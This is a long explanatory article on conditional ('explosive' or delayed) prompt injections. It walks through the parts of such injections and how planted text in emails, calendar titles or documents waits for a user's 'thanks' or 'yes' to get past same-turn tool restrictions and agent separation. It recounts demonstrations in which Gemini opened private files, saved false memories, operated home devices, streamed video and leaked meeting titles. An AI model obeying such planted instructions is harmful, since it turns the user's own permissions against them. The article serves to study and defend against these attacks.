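# Prompt injections that wait for a user's later reply

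## Turns, tools and approval in an AI assistant

An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, document or calendar invitation, worded so that an AI assistant will act on it only after the user's next message. The user asks the assistant to read the item, gets an ordinary answer and replies with something like "thanks" or "yes". The assistant then carries out the attacker's instruction as if the user had just asked for it.

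Text of this kind is a conditional injection, an instruction with a condition attached. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "explosive prompt" and contrasts it with the more familiar imperative injection, which tells the assistant to act at once. In the paper's two-turn example, the assistant at first does only the harmless job it was given, and the harm comes one message later, when the user says thanks. The delay matters because some safeguards in these products apply when the assistant reads text, and what they protect depends on how the assistant retains text and takes actions.

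### What the model reads

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context when it answers. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context as all the text the model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The context contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message so far, any documents and images, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever those tools have returned. The messages include the model's earlier replies, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

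Suppose a user asks for the week's appointments, and one of them is titled "Choir practice, bring the blue folder". The title enters the context with the rest of the calendar, and it is still there if the user next asks about the weather. Chat products may drop the oldest material once the context window is full, and developers can have long conversations summarised to save space. But Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, and a sentence from two messages ago is well within that limit.

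Here, a turn means one user message and everything the assistant says and does before the next user message. It may include several steps, such as looking up a calendar, reading the result and writing a summary. Developers sometimes count differently. Anthropic's diagrams, for example, number the return of a tool's result as a separate turn. But the safeguards discussed here run from one user message to the next.

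The model receives all of this as one sequence. Software marks the parts with tags that name a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, while the model should use a tool's output as information and never treat it as instructions. But the tags are in the same stream of tokens as the text they label, and the model has to learn in training to respect them.

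Ye and colleagues tried to measure how well a model learns to distinguish text by its tags. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell which tag enclosed a passage, using identical text under each tag so that the classifiers couldn't rely on wording. Then they removed the tags from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it, including the model's reasoning, in user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, one of the models tested, the style of the reasoning passages outweighed the new tags, and the classifiers still scored those passages at 85% as the model's own reasoning and at 2% as user text.

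Still, models do not obey every order they come across. In a separate test, the same researchers hid a plain command in a web page telling an agent to upload a file of secrets, and all but one of the models obeyed it in 0 to 2% of runs (gpt-oss-20b did in 26%). The researchers attributed this resistance mostly to the models having seen similar attacks in training and recognising the pattern. If that is right, a model's record against known wordings is weak evidence of how well it would resist unfamiliar ones.

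Older kinds of software can offer firmer protection than a learned tendency. A database that uses parameterised queries will never run what a visitor types into a form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because internally they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. Google security staff Díaz, Kern and Olive likewise write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025) that current models do not rigorously separate a user's instructions from untrusted outside text.

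### Tools, agents and saved memory

A model that only writes text can mislead its user, but it needs tools to do something like open a window. As Google describes the process to developers, the programmer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a purpose and the parameters it needs. When a request seems to call for one of them, the model writes a short structured message, known as a tool call, that names the function and fills in the parameters. The application then reads the message and runs the function, which the model cannot do itself. Before the function runs, ordinary software can refuse the call or ask the user a question.

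What a hijacked assistant can do depends on the tools it can use. Díaz and colleagues include tools for sending email, querying databases, accessing file systems and controlling smart devices among the possibilities, and they note that the potential damage grows directly with the agent's access.

Large assistants often divide this work. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe the Google Gemini assistants they studied in early 2025. A main model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, breaks the request into tasks and passes each task to an agent with its own tools. One agent handles Gmail, another the calendar, and another the lights and locks connected to Google Home. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, so the calendar agent cannot call the home agent directly. Each agent's context stays private, and the orchestrator gets back only the agent's output.

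This arrangement is meant to contain attacks. A malicious sentence that reaches the calendar agent should be able to affect only the use of calendar tools. But the agent's output has to be useful to the user, so an agent that looks up the week's events must return their titles, and the person who sent an invitation chose its title. A malicious sentence in a title can therefore reach the orchestrator, which has access to the other agents.

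Saved memory carries text further still. Nassi and colleagues distinguish the short-term memory of a Gemini session, which is the ongoing conversation, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions and includes "Saved Info" about the user. A user can type an entry into the settings or, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains, ask Gemini during a chat to remember something. The second route means that a conversation can also trigger a write to memory. A false entry can affect answers a month later, after the user has closed the chat that produced it.

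### Someone else's instructions, the user's authority

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that an assistant will read on a user's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who does not use the recruiter's software directly but hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the CV for interview. Attackers can reach a personal assistant through even more ordinary content, such as email, which anyone who knows the user's address can send. Calendar invitations can also carry instructions, although Nassi and colleagues point out that the user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically.

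The first systematic account came from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier writers on prompt injection had mostly pictured a user typing malicious text into a chatbot, often to get round its content rules. Greshake and colleagues treated the user as the victim. They classified the ways an injection could arrive: text left on a web page for a search to find, text sent by email, text that a user unwittingly copies and pastes, and small injections that fetch larger ones. They also classified the possible damage, from data theft to messages that spread themselves between mailboxes, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion systems and applications they had built themselves. Their central comparison has aged better than these demonstrations, which used products from early 2023. Once a model retrieves outside text, they argued,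 processing that text is like running code from an unknown source. They also recognised that an injection copied into an assistant's memory could outlast the session.

A stranger has no access to the user's mail or heating, but the assistant does, and a prompt injection lets the stranger use that access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes a company that sold time on its computers and kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics there, so the operating system gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records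 were lost.

No component had malfunctioned, but the compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed replacing bare file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would then write the debugging output using a capability that the user had supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

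An AI assistant is a deputy in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the user's permissions, and it reads text by people who have none of them. The remedy is harder to apply to an assistant because it receives the user's instructions and a stranger's text in a single stream, whereas the compiler's programmers could have given it a way to keep its two kinds of request apart. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, preferably with rules that do not depend on the model's judgement.

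### The same-turn restriction

Security researcher Johann Rehberger came across one such rule in November 2023 while testing Google Bard, since renamed Gemini. He describes it in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Bard's tools were then called extensions, and Rehberger gave the assistant untrusted content, in one case an image, with instructions to call several of them. The Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions ran, but the Workspace extension, which opens the user's email and documents, did not.

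From this pattern Rehberger inferred a same-turn restriction: if untrusted content has entered the context during a turn, the assistant will not call certain sensitive tools in that turn. Distinguishing between tools is sensible, because an unwanted hotel search is a nuisance, but a search of someone's private files brings their contents into the chat, where a second trick might send them to an attacker. He had in mind a known method in which the assistant displays an image whose web address contains the stolen text, so that loading the image delivers the text to the attacker. Google had fixed that leak in Gemini by the time he wrote. He also expected future extensions that could write or post as well as read, which would let attacks do more harm. About a year later, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reported that the restriction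 also appeared to cover the tool that saves memories.

The restriction is meant to prevent the assistant from opening the user's private data, or changing anything in the user's name, because of a stranger's text it has just read. David C quotes a broader principle from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Bard's rule did roughly this for one turn. Sensitive tools became available again when the user sent another message, presumably because a new message is normally a new request. If a planted instruction tells the assistant to wait for that message, the assistant can then use those tools to carry it out.

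The rule requires nothing from the user, who may never learn that it exists. It also doesn't determine whether the user wants a particular action, so a product has to ask them.

### Confirmation

A confirmation step requires the user to approve an action before the software carries it out. Díaz and colleagues recommend it for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments or changing security settings. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example from Gemini. A user asks Gemini to delete everything on their calendar for a certain Saturday. Gemini finds three events, shows their details and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. Google says this is meant to prevent operations from going through immediately or undetected.

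Unlike the same-turn restriction, a confirmation requirement does not depend on where text came from or when it arrived. Even if an attacker has completely taken over the model's plan, the action should stop until a person has seen what it is and agreed to it. This protection works only if the request for approval names the real action. A user who types "yes" to another question, such as whether they would like to hear more about a topic, has not approved the action, but an assistant working from a stream of text may treat that reply as consent.

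Products also differ in what they ask about. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such controls, runtime approval is the only type that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. Most of the 15 systems it covers ask about single commands or calls. The coding agent Claude Code asks before each terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions asks before each call to an outside service. Some systems let users set rules for which actions to allow, refuse or ask about. A person who has clicked through twenty harmless requests may not read the next one closely, and the survey treats measures against this approval fatigue as a separate design matter.

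Google uses deterministic defences, not just the model's judgement, to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation among these defences, along with policies on which tools may follow one another. A central policy engine governs them, and Google's engineers can change the settings without retraining a model.

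## How planted text waits for a user's reply

An attacker who plants text in an email or an invitation has to write all of it in advance. In the threat model of Szczepaniak and colleagues, the attacker controls some of what the assistant will retrieve but cannot see the system prompt, the user's messages or the conversation as it goes on. The attacker must therefore specify an action and the event that triggers it, and guess what the user is likely to say.

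### The parts of a conditional injection

Szczepaniak and colleagues divide such text into four parts. The action, which they call the payload, is what the attacker wants done. The trigger is the event that should set it off, such as the user saying thanks. A condition word like "if", "when" or "once" joins the two. The text may also include framing that makes the instruction seem legitimate, such as a claim that the assistant is working as the user's auditor. An ordinary imperative injection has an action and perhaps some framing, but no condition word or trigger.

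The parts can come in different orders, and each can be worded in many ways. To generate examples, the researchers assembled 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 actions. These combine in 798,720 ways before the generator adds framing, which it does about 40% of the time.

Their definition leaves the wording aside and compares the tool calls that the assistant makes in two inferences. An inference here is a run of the model in answer to a user's message. In slightly simplified notation, let *P* be the planted text, *R* the user's original request and *t* the trigger:

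- In inference *j1*, *P* enters the context, and calls(*R*, with *P*) = calls(*R*, without *P*).
- In inference *j2*, the user sends a message of the form (any words) + *t* + (any words), and calls(message, with *P*) = the attacker's tool calls.

The assistant first carries out the original request as if the planted text were not there. When a later message from the user contains the trigger, alone or among other words, the assistant makes the attacker's tool call.

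The definition compares only tool calls, so the assistant's first answer can contain an odd extra sentence and still count as normal. The paper describes a trigger that arrives in a later turn, but its notation requires only that *j2* be no earlier than *j1*, so both could be the same inference. The notation also requires the trigger to appear in the user's message, so it doesn't cover conditions on who the user is or what day it is, though the paper discusses those too.

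*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a broader family, sleeper attacks, in which the attacker achieves their aim only in an interaction after the one where the text is planted. The definition does not require the assistant to complete the original request.

Rehberger calls the technique delayed tool invocation when the attacker's action is a tool call in a later turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues say their explosive prompts differ from his work partly because theirs respond to harmless phrases from the user, but the later of his two Gemini demonstrations on Embrace The Red also used ordinary words, including "yes" and "sure". The clearer difference is that they ran a controlled comparison, while he reported individual demonstrations.

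### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can read a user's calendar and control the lights at home. An outsider sends the user an invitation whose title contains a condition (the user says thanks) and an action (switch on the hall lamp). The table shows the attack over two turns.

| Step | Who wrote the new text | What the context now holds | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: the user asks what is on this week | The user | The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request | Calls the calendar tool |
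| Turn 1: the calendar returns its entries | The user, except for the outsider's title | The earlier text, plus the condition and the action | Leaves the lamp alone, since the user has not said thanks |
| Turn 1: the assistant answers | The model | The earlier text, plus a summary of the week | Lists the events and stops |
| Turn 2: the user says thanks | The user | The earlier text, plus the trigger | Calls the lamp tool |
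| Turn 2: the lamp reports that it is on | The home-control software | The earlier text, plus the tool's result | Writes a polite reply |

The model rereads its context each time it answers. The planted text is there from the first turn, but its condition isn't met until the user's reply in the second. Nothing runs while the text "waits" between the two turns, so there is no timer or hidden program for security software to find.

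A good assistant should also be able to follow conditional instructions. A user might reasonably ask at six o'clock for the lights to go off when they say goodnight. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore describe the attack as exploiting correct instruction-following, applied to text that the model should not obey. The model in the example interprets the condition correctly but mistakenly treats it as set by the user rather than by a stranger.

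### Where the condition survives

The lamp comes on only if the condition is in the assistant's context when the user says thanks. It can be there because the calendar's output is still part of the conversation. The controlled comparison relied on this by planting the condition in a document or other retrieved item that the assistant read.

The condition can also persist in the assistant's own reply. In both Gemini tests that Rehberger describes on Embrace The Red, the planted text led the assistant to repeat the condition in its answer, as though it were part of the material the user had asked about. The conversation then contained a copy of the condition written by the model.

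Copying planted text into an agent's output matters most when an assistant divides its work among several agents, like the version of Gemini that Nassi and colleagues studied. In that version, a planted condition reached the model that could call on the home agent only if the calendar agent included the condition in its output.

A copy in the assistant's reply also looks more trustworthy than the original. The calendar's output is tagged as coming from a tool, but the reply is tagged as the assistant's, with no record that one sentence came from a stranger. A model usually has good reason to stand by what it has told the user, and if it has just offered to do something and the user says yes, it should do it. A copied condition can therefore make the attacker's instruction look like an arrangement between the assistant and the user.

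Rehberger gives a similar explanation on Embrace The Red: when the user says the trigger word, Gemini behaves as if the user had explicitly asked for the tool. Rewording the condition in the assistant's own style may also help the attacker, because it would leave fewer signs of the condition's origin. This is an inference from a different experiment, in which Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. Rehberger's tests did not compare a copied condition with one left in the document, so they don't show how much the copying added.

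Copying the condition into the assistant's reply risks exposing the attack, because the user can read it there. In Rehberger's later demonstration, the condition was in plain view in the middle of the assistant's answer. He expects such sentences to become harder to notice as models handle longer contexts and write longer responses.

### Kinds of trigger

The broadest trigger is whatever the user says next. In his first account on Embrace The Red, Rehberger tied the action to the user's next request. Nassi and colleagues used a condition almost as broad in some of their invitations, which any English word of more than two letters would satisfy. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent was to complete the planted task before turning to any new request. The user is very likely to meet a trigger this broad, but the attacker can't choose when. The user may be in the middle of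 something important and watching the screen closely.

Other triggers are words that people often use to close a conversation. Nassi and colleagues used "thanks", "thank you", "sure" and "great" to set off actions in Gemini. In experiments by Szczepaniak and colleagues, closings such as "thanks" and "bye" worked better overall than the other two types of trigger they tried, which were words for tasks and what they call meta references.

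The researchers connect this result with inattention, since people who are saying goodbye are unlikely to examine what the assistant does next. That gives an attacker a good reason to choose a closing, but it does not explain the measurements, because the user's messages in the experiment came from a script. The differences must lie in how the models responded. One possible explanation is that a bare "thanks" leaves the model with no other work to do, unlike a request to summarise some emails. The experiment did not test this.

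An attacker can also have the assistant ask a question and make the user's answer the trigger. In the later demonstration on Embrace The Red, the assistant ended its summary by offering to tell the user more. A reply of "yes", "sure" or "no" would set off the planted action, so even declining the offer would trigger it. Because the attacker had written the question, they no longer needed to guess what the user would say.

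Li and colleagues tested planted instructions that left out details an attacker would not know, so the agent had to get them from the user before it could act. In one simulated run, a user asked about coffee shops. The agent first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access to the repository, and then answered the question about coffee shops. Across the conditions where planted text persisted, agents obtained all the missing details in 50.9% of runs. But another language model played the user, with instructions to be generally cooperative, and a real person might well question why the agent needed those details.

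Researchers have also done some testing of conditions based on the user's task. The controlled comparison included task words, and *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes experiments with rules that an agent has stored in its memory. Each rule applies to an everyday job, such as sending an email, creating a calendar event or editing a document. A later request for that job activates the rule, even though the request is ordinary and contains nothing malicious. More selective conditions, such as acting only during a code review or the analysis of a confidential document, are still only proposals by Szczepaniak and colleagues.

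The main evidence for conditions on the user's identity comes from early 2024. Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* describes Rehberger's test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had access to each user's name, job title and manager. He sent himself and two other people an email containing a biography of Albert Einstein and a separate instruction tied to each recipient's name. The three then joined a video call and asked Copilot to analyse the email.

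Copilot followed the instruction written for each user. It greeted Rehberger with the words the email prescribed for him and told one of his friends that access was denied. For the other friend, it summarised the biography but replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington. Willison (2024), in *3rd March 2024*, an entry on his link blog, notes that this targeting requires the tool to know who is using it. Microsoft told Rehberger that the behaviour did not require immediate servicing.

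The test shows that one planted text can produce different results for different people. Copilot responded in the same turn that it read the email, and only its wording changed, so the test does not show a delayed action. An attacker could in principle combine an identity condition, which determines who is targeted, with a trigger word such as "thanks", which determines when the injection takes effect, but Rehberger did not try this here. He mentions the user's job title, and whether the user wants a summary or a translation, as other possible conditions. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, which describes a later attack that extracted personal information, he lists an identity condition as an optional addition.

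Szczepaniak and colleagues also propose making delayed attacks conditional on identity, a date, or an outside event, but leave these conditions to future work. For a date condition to work in a chat assistant, the model would need to know the date, and someone would have to message it on the chosen day, since it does nothing until it receives a message.

### Trained backdoors and saved instructions

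A backdoor in a trained model looks similar from the outside, because the model behaves normally until a particular cue appears and then does something harmful. To install a backdoor, an attacker needs to poison the training data or change the model's weights, which are the numerical values set during training. Szczepaniak and colleagues compare explosive prompts to backdoors but stress that an attacker using an explosive prompt needs much less access, only to one document that the assistant will read.

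A trained backdoor is in the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model is used, and no sentence in the conversation reveals it. A conditional injection affects only conversations that contain the planted text. Someone who finds that text can read and delete it, whereas removing a backdoor means changing the model. Training can also attach a behaviour to a meaningless string of characters, but an injected condition works only if the model can interpret it and then follows it.

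An instruction saved in memory is closer to the technique, and one attack can combine a planted condition with saved memory. In Rehberger's demonstration against Gemini, the condition was in the conversation, and when it was met, Gemini saved false facts about the user. Those facts could then influence later answers without any trigger word.

Li and colleagues compared three places where planted instructions can persist: the conversation, a memory store, and reusable skills, which are notes the agent can consult and update on how to do certain kinds of task. Text in the conversation stays there, but with memory the agent has to save the text and retrieve it later, and the attack can fail at either step or afterwards. Across seven models, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of the runs that tested planted instructions, but the attack succeeded in 32.4%.

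A failed attempt of this sort can still do harm later, because an instruction saved to memory, unlike one that exists only in the conversation, carries over to new sessions. The researchers took runs in which the agent had saved the instruction but not acted on it, opened a new session and sent another harmless request. Among cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had written the instruction to memory, the extra attempt raised the success rate from 41.0% to 85.6%.

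### What makes the attack fail

Starting a new chat removes a condition that exists only in the conversation. Rehberger's memory demonstration on Embrace The Red depended on the user continuing in the same chat. But an invitation stays on the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the persistence of the Gemini calendar attack as dependent on retrieval. If the user asks about upcoming events again, the assistant may load the invitation's title into the new conversation.

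A planted condition may also fail in a longer conversation. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested only two-turn episodes, but they say that dropped context, summarising or a change of topic might stop the condition from working. A summary could, however, keep the planted sentence.

Li and colleagues have some evidence on longer sessions, but only for planted false facts, such as a wrong product number, not for instructions. When they extended sessions to as many as 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for facts left in the conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for facts stored in skills. Distance within a conversation seems to make planted text less effective but not harmless.

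The user may never say the trigger. Many people read an answer and close the app without saying thanks, so the hall lamp stays off. Broad conditions and questions from the assistant both make the user more likely to set off the trigger.

Some models carry out the planted action before the user replies. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested, did so during the first turn in 10.3% of cases. The user is still harmed, but the attack has become an ordinary immediate injection, which a same-turn restriction might stop.

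The two Qwen2.5 models in the same study, by contrast, rarely complied, and they often identified the planted text as a phishing attempt. But a model's refusal in one setting doesn't reliably predict its refusal in another. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never carried out an instruction left in the conversation, but it did so in about 35% of runs when the instruction was in memory or a skill.

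Finally, the model may try to comply but be unable to act. The user may have no connected lamp, or their version of the assistant may lack the necessary tool. Nassi and colleagues note that Gemini's tools varied between devices and that their attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android. The software may also block the call, or the user may decline a confirmation request that names the hall lamp, even though the planted condition is still in the conversation.

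## Demonstrations against Gemini's Workspace tools, memory and home controls

Researchers have published three demonstrations in which Gemini acted on planted text after the user's next reply. Rehberger carried out the first in November 2023, when the product was still called Bard, and the second about a year later. Nassi and colleagues followed in early 2025 with a much wider range of tools. All of them used their own accounts and played both attacker and victim, so they knew which reply the planted text required. Their results show what Gemini would do after that reply, but not how many real users would have given it.

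### A private document opened by the next request

Rehberger had noticed that Bard would not call the Workspace extension in the same turn that it read untrusted content. He acknowledges on Embrace The Red that planting instructions for later was already a fairly obvious idea, but he wanted to know whether such instructions could make the assistant open private files in a later turn without the user knowingly authorising it.

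The injection was planted in an email. It labeled everything before it as an introduction and supplied a sentence for the assistant to print as the real content. That sentence was an instruction to wait for a new request from the user, then search Google Drive for a document about cats and display its full text. A Google Doc in the account served as the private file.

Rehberger, acting as the user, asked Gemini to retrieve the email. The answer put the planted sentence into the conversation, but Gemini did not open the document yet. When he sent his next request, Gemini called the Workspace extension and brought the document's text into the chat. Any new request met the condition, so it did not have to mention cats or files.

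The document appeared in the user's chat, which the attacker could not see, so no data left the account. Rehberger considered the impact limited for the time being because the image leak had already been fixed.

The search was also easier for Rehberger because he knew that the account held a document about cats, whereas a stranger would have to guess at a topic and hope the search found something useful. The post describes one successful run, with a video, but does not give the number of attempts. It also does not describe a matching email that asked for the document immediately, so the evidence that the delay made the difference comes from the earlier tests that revealed the same-turn restriction.

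### False personal details in saved memory

In the Drive test Gemini only read a file, but by late 2024 it also had a tool that could write to long-term memory. Google had added this feature for Gemini Advanced subscribers, and Rehberger paid for a month's subscription to test it.

This time the user uploaded a document that opened with the planted instructions and continued with ordinary text about Albert Einstein, so most of the summary would look normal. The instructions told Gemini to end the summary with the condition, then offer further, unique material about Einstein and ask whether the user would like to learn more.

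Rehberger asked Gemini for a summary, which ended with the condition and the question. When he answered "yes", Gemini called the memory tool and saved a nickname for him, an age of 102, a fondness for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat. He found these entries on the page that lists saved information, then asked Gemini his age to confirm that it would use the false memory.

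According to Embrace The Red, Gemini displays a clear notice when it calls the memory tool, with a link to the page of saved information. A user who followed the link would see the false entries immediately. But Gemini did not ask for approval, and a user waiting to hear more about Einstein might overlook the notice. Rehberger recommended that Gemini require explicit confirmation before it saves a memory.

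He chose obviously false details. A wrong but plausible entry, such as a food allergy the user doesn't have, would be harder to spot and could do more damage, but he did not test one. He also did not save a standing instruction or take any data from the account. He used only an uploaded file in this test, but mentions email attachments and shared documents as other possible routes into memory.

OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, goes further than the test's results when it refers to permanent corruption and a path to data theft. The false details persisted across sessions, but the user could find them in a list, and the demonstration involved no theft. However, the entry classifies the test as a hazard rather than an incident because Rehberger had shown the attack only in controlled research.

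### The 14 scenarios in "Invitation Is All You Need"

Nassi and colleagues put their injections in text that an outsider can send without the user's help, unlike an uploaded document, which the user must choose to upload. They mainly used the titles of calendar invitations, and in a few cases the subject lines of emails. The user then had to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent emails and, in most tests, reply to the answer. The researchers tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant.

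Most of the planted titles began with text imitating the end of the calendar data, followed by a false statement that the user had asked Gemini to take on a new role and an instruction to wait for the user before acting. Several also included the name of the tool to use. The false statement attributed the attacker's instruction to the one person Gemini should obey. The researchers did not test titles with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

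The paper's abstract says that the researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. Its detailed descriptions report tests of 11.

| Scenario | Planted in | User's reply | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Calendar title | Almost any word | Google Assistant read out a false diagnosis and abuse |
| Spam | Calendar title | Thanks | Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project, with a link |
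| Phishing | None tested | None tested | Inferred from the spam test |
| False memories | None tested | None tested | Credited to Rehberger and not repeated |
| Changing the calendar | Calendar title | Almost any word | Gemini deleted a random event, and added events in another test |
| Windows | Calendar title | Thanks or similar | Gemini opened them |
| Boiler | Calendar title | Thanks or similar | Gemini turned it on |
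| Lights | Calendar title | Thanks or similar | Gemini switched them on |
| File download | Calendar title | Thanks | The phone's browser began a download |
| Location | Calendar title | Thanks | A web request revealed the phone's approximate location |
| Video | Calendar title or email subject | Thanks or similar | Zoom opened and streamed the user's video |
| Leaked meetings | Two calendar titles | Thanks | A web request carried six meeting titles |
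| Leaked emails | Email subject | Thanks | A web request carried the subject of one email |
| Worm | None tested | None tested | Argued to be possible |

Two of the tests do not fit the delayed-trigger pattern neatly. In the spam test, the planted text set no trigger word and told Gemini to make the recommendation in every later reply, so the user's thanks just happened to be the next message. In the abusive speech test, the paper describes Google Assistant reading the text aloud when the user asked about meetings, but WIRED's news report on the research, *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), places the speech after the user had thanked Gemini.

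Google and the researchers also disagree about the entry point. Andy Wen, a senior security product director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. The paper does describe tests with email subjects, and an attacker who used email would not need the victim's calendar to accept a stranger's invitation. The paper's summary table lists Google Docs as the route for the speech, spam and phishing scenarios, but the text says that the speech and spam attacks used calendar titles, and phishing had no test of its own.

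### The scenarios without a test

A small change would turn the spam test into a phishing attack. If Gemini will recommend a link chosen by an outsider, that link could lead to a page that collects passwords. The paper argues that people may trust such a link more from Google's assistant than from an email. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone would enter a password. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* describes a phishing link disguised as an address on the code-sharing site GitHub, a detail that is not in the paper's account.

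The researchers reason that a worm could spread if planted text made Gemini extract a user's contacts from email and send them to the attacker's server, which would then email the same text to each contact. Their email test extracted one subject line from one account. It did not collect contacts or send a message to another victim, so the repeated spread that defines a worm remains hypothetical. Yet the abstract for the DEF CON talk by Nassi and colleagues refers to 15 exploitations and lists launching a worm among the things attackers could do.

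The paper's stated reason for leaving out a memory test is that Rehberger had already demonstrated one. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later post from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reports that the team's delayed triggers had worked for Gemini's other tools but had failed to make it save information to long-term memory or schedule recurring actions. The post suggests that Google had a stricter check on these long-term features, but this was a guess based on how Gemini behaved.

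The team's set of delayed attacks, the largest on Gemini, did not reproduce Rehberger's memory attack, so a method that worked on one tool could fail on another. This doesn't disprove Rehberger's result, because he had tested a different entry point, with a question that invited the user's "yes", and Google may have changed Gemini in the meantime.

Google called the paper's techniques "theoretical" in a statement that Nassi, Cohen and Yair also reproduce on their project website. That description fits the worm, but the researchers recorded the home-control tests on video.

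### Home devices in a Tel Aviv flat

The three home tests used a flat in Tel Aviv with connected lights, a boiler and motorised shutters. When the user asked about the week's events, Gemini answered without operating any of the devices. Once the user said "thanks", Gemini operated the device named in the planted title. WIRED reports that the researchers believed this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

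Accounts differ on whether Gemini opened windows or shutters. The paper says that Gemini opened the windows and warns that burglars could get in. WIRED describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in the living room and kitchen. Raised shutters would expose the residents to view, but the windows themselves might still be closed. The paper's appendix also mistakenly prints the command for the windows in the planted text for the lights.

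The paper gives the user's email address as the only prerequisite for these attacks. That may be enough to deliver an invitation, but the user must also have a suitable device connected to Google Home. In the boiler test, the researchers knew what was in the flat and referred to the device by name. An outsider could guess that a home has lights, but would be less likely to guess correctly about motorised shutters. The paper's possible attackers also include a spouse or a former friend, who would already know which devices the home has.

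### From the calendar agent to the home agent

To operate these devices, the planted text had to get past the separation between Gemini's agents. SafeBreach explains that Google's safeguards stopped an injection from activating an unrelated agent immediately, so the team adopted Rehberger's delayed triggers.

When the user asked about the week, the calendar agent returned the planted title along with the other events, so the condition in that title entered the context of the orchestrator, Gemini's main model. The orchestrator did not call the home agent during that turn. When the user then said "thanks", the orchestrator treated the condition as met and started the home agent, which it had permission to do.

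Separating the agents thus restricted which component could send a command, but it did not stop planted text from influencing that component. The home agent received its task from the proper component, which was following a sentence from an invitation. The paper calls this automatic agent invocation and distinguishes it from the calendar deletions, in which the agent that read the planted text also carried out the harmful action.

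### Video calls and leaked titles

On Android phones, the researchers also got Gemini to act outside Google's own services. Gemini's utilities agent could open web addresses, and some addresses open an installed app instead of a web page. A Zoom meeting link, for example, can open Zoom, which then runs with the permissions the user has already given it. Zoom had access to the camera, so Gemini did not need that access itself.

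In this test, the planted link led to a meeting run by the attacker. After the user replied, Gemini opened the link, and Zoom joined the meeting and streamed video of the user. In a version WIRED describes, Gemini asked whether there was anything else it could do, and the video call started after the user said "no".

The same ability to open links also gave the researchers a way to get data out, which Rehberger had lacked in 2023. A web address can contain extra text, and the server that receives the request can record it. The researchers split the instructions for leaking meeting titles between two invitations. In the first, they instructed Gemini to add a link, presented as a source, to its answer about the calendar, with the names of the day's events in the address. In the second, they instructed it to open that link when the user said "thanks". Gemini opened the browser, and the attacker's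 server received the titles of six meetings. The researchers appear to have invented these meetings for the test, since they had names such as "generic meeting".

The email version needed only one planted subject line. With it, the attacker instructed Gemini to answer a question about the user's emails by listing some of them, adding a link that contained the subject of a message from a particular sender, and ending with an instruction to open the link when the user thanked it. Gemini therefore wrote the second condition into its own answer, as it had in Rehberger's tests. The paper describes this as exfiltrating a user's emails, but the reported request contained one subject line and no message text.

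The location and download tests had similar limits. In the location test, the web request gave the attacker the phone's IP address, which the researchers used to estimate the user's location. Such an estimate might identify a town or neighbourhood, but seldom a particular house. In the download test, the browser began to download a file, but the researchers did not report that the phone opened or installed it.

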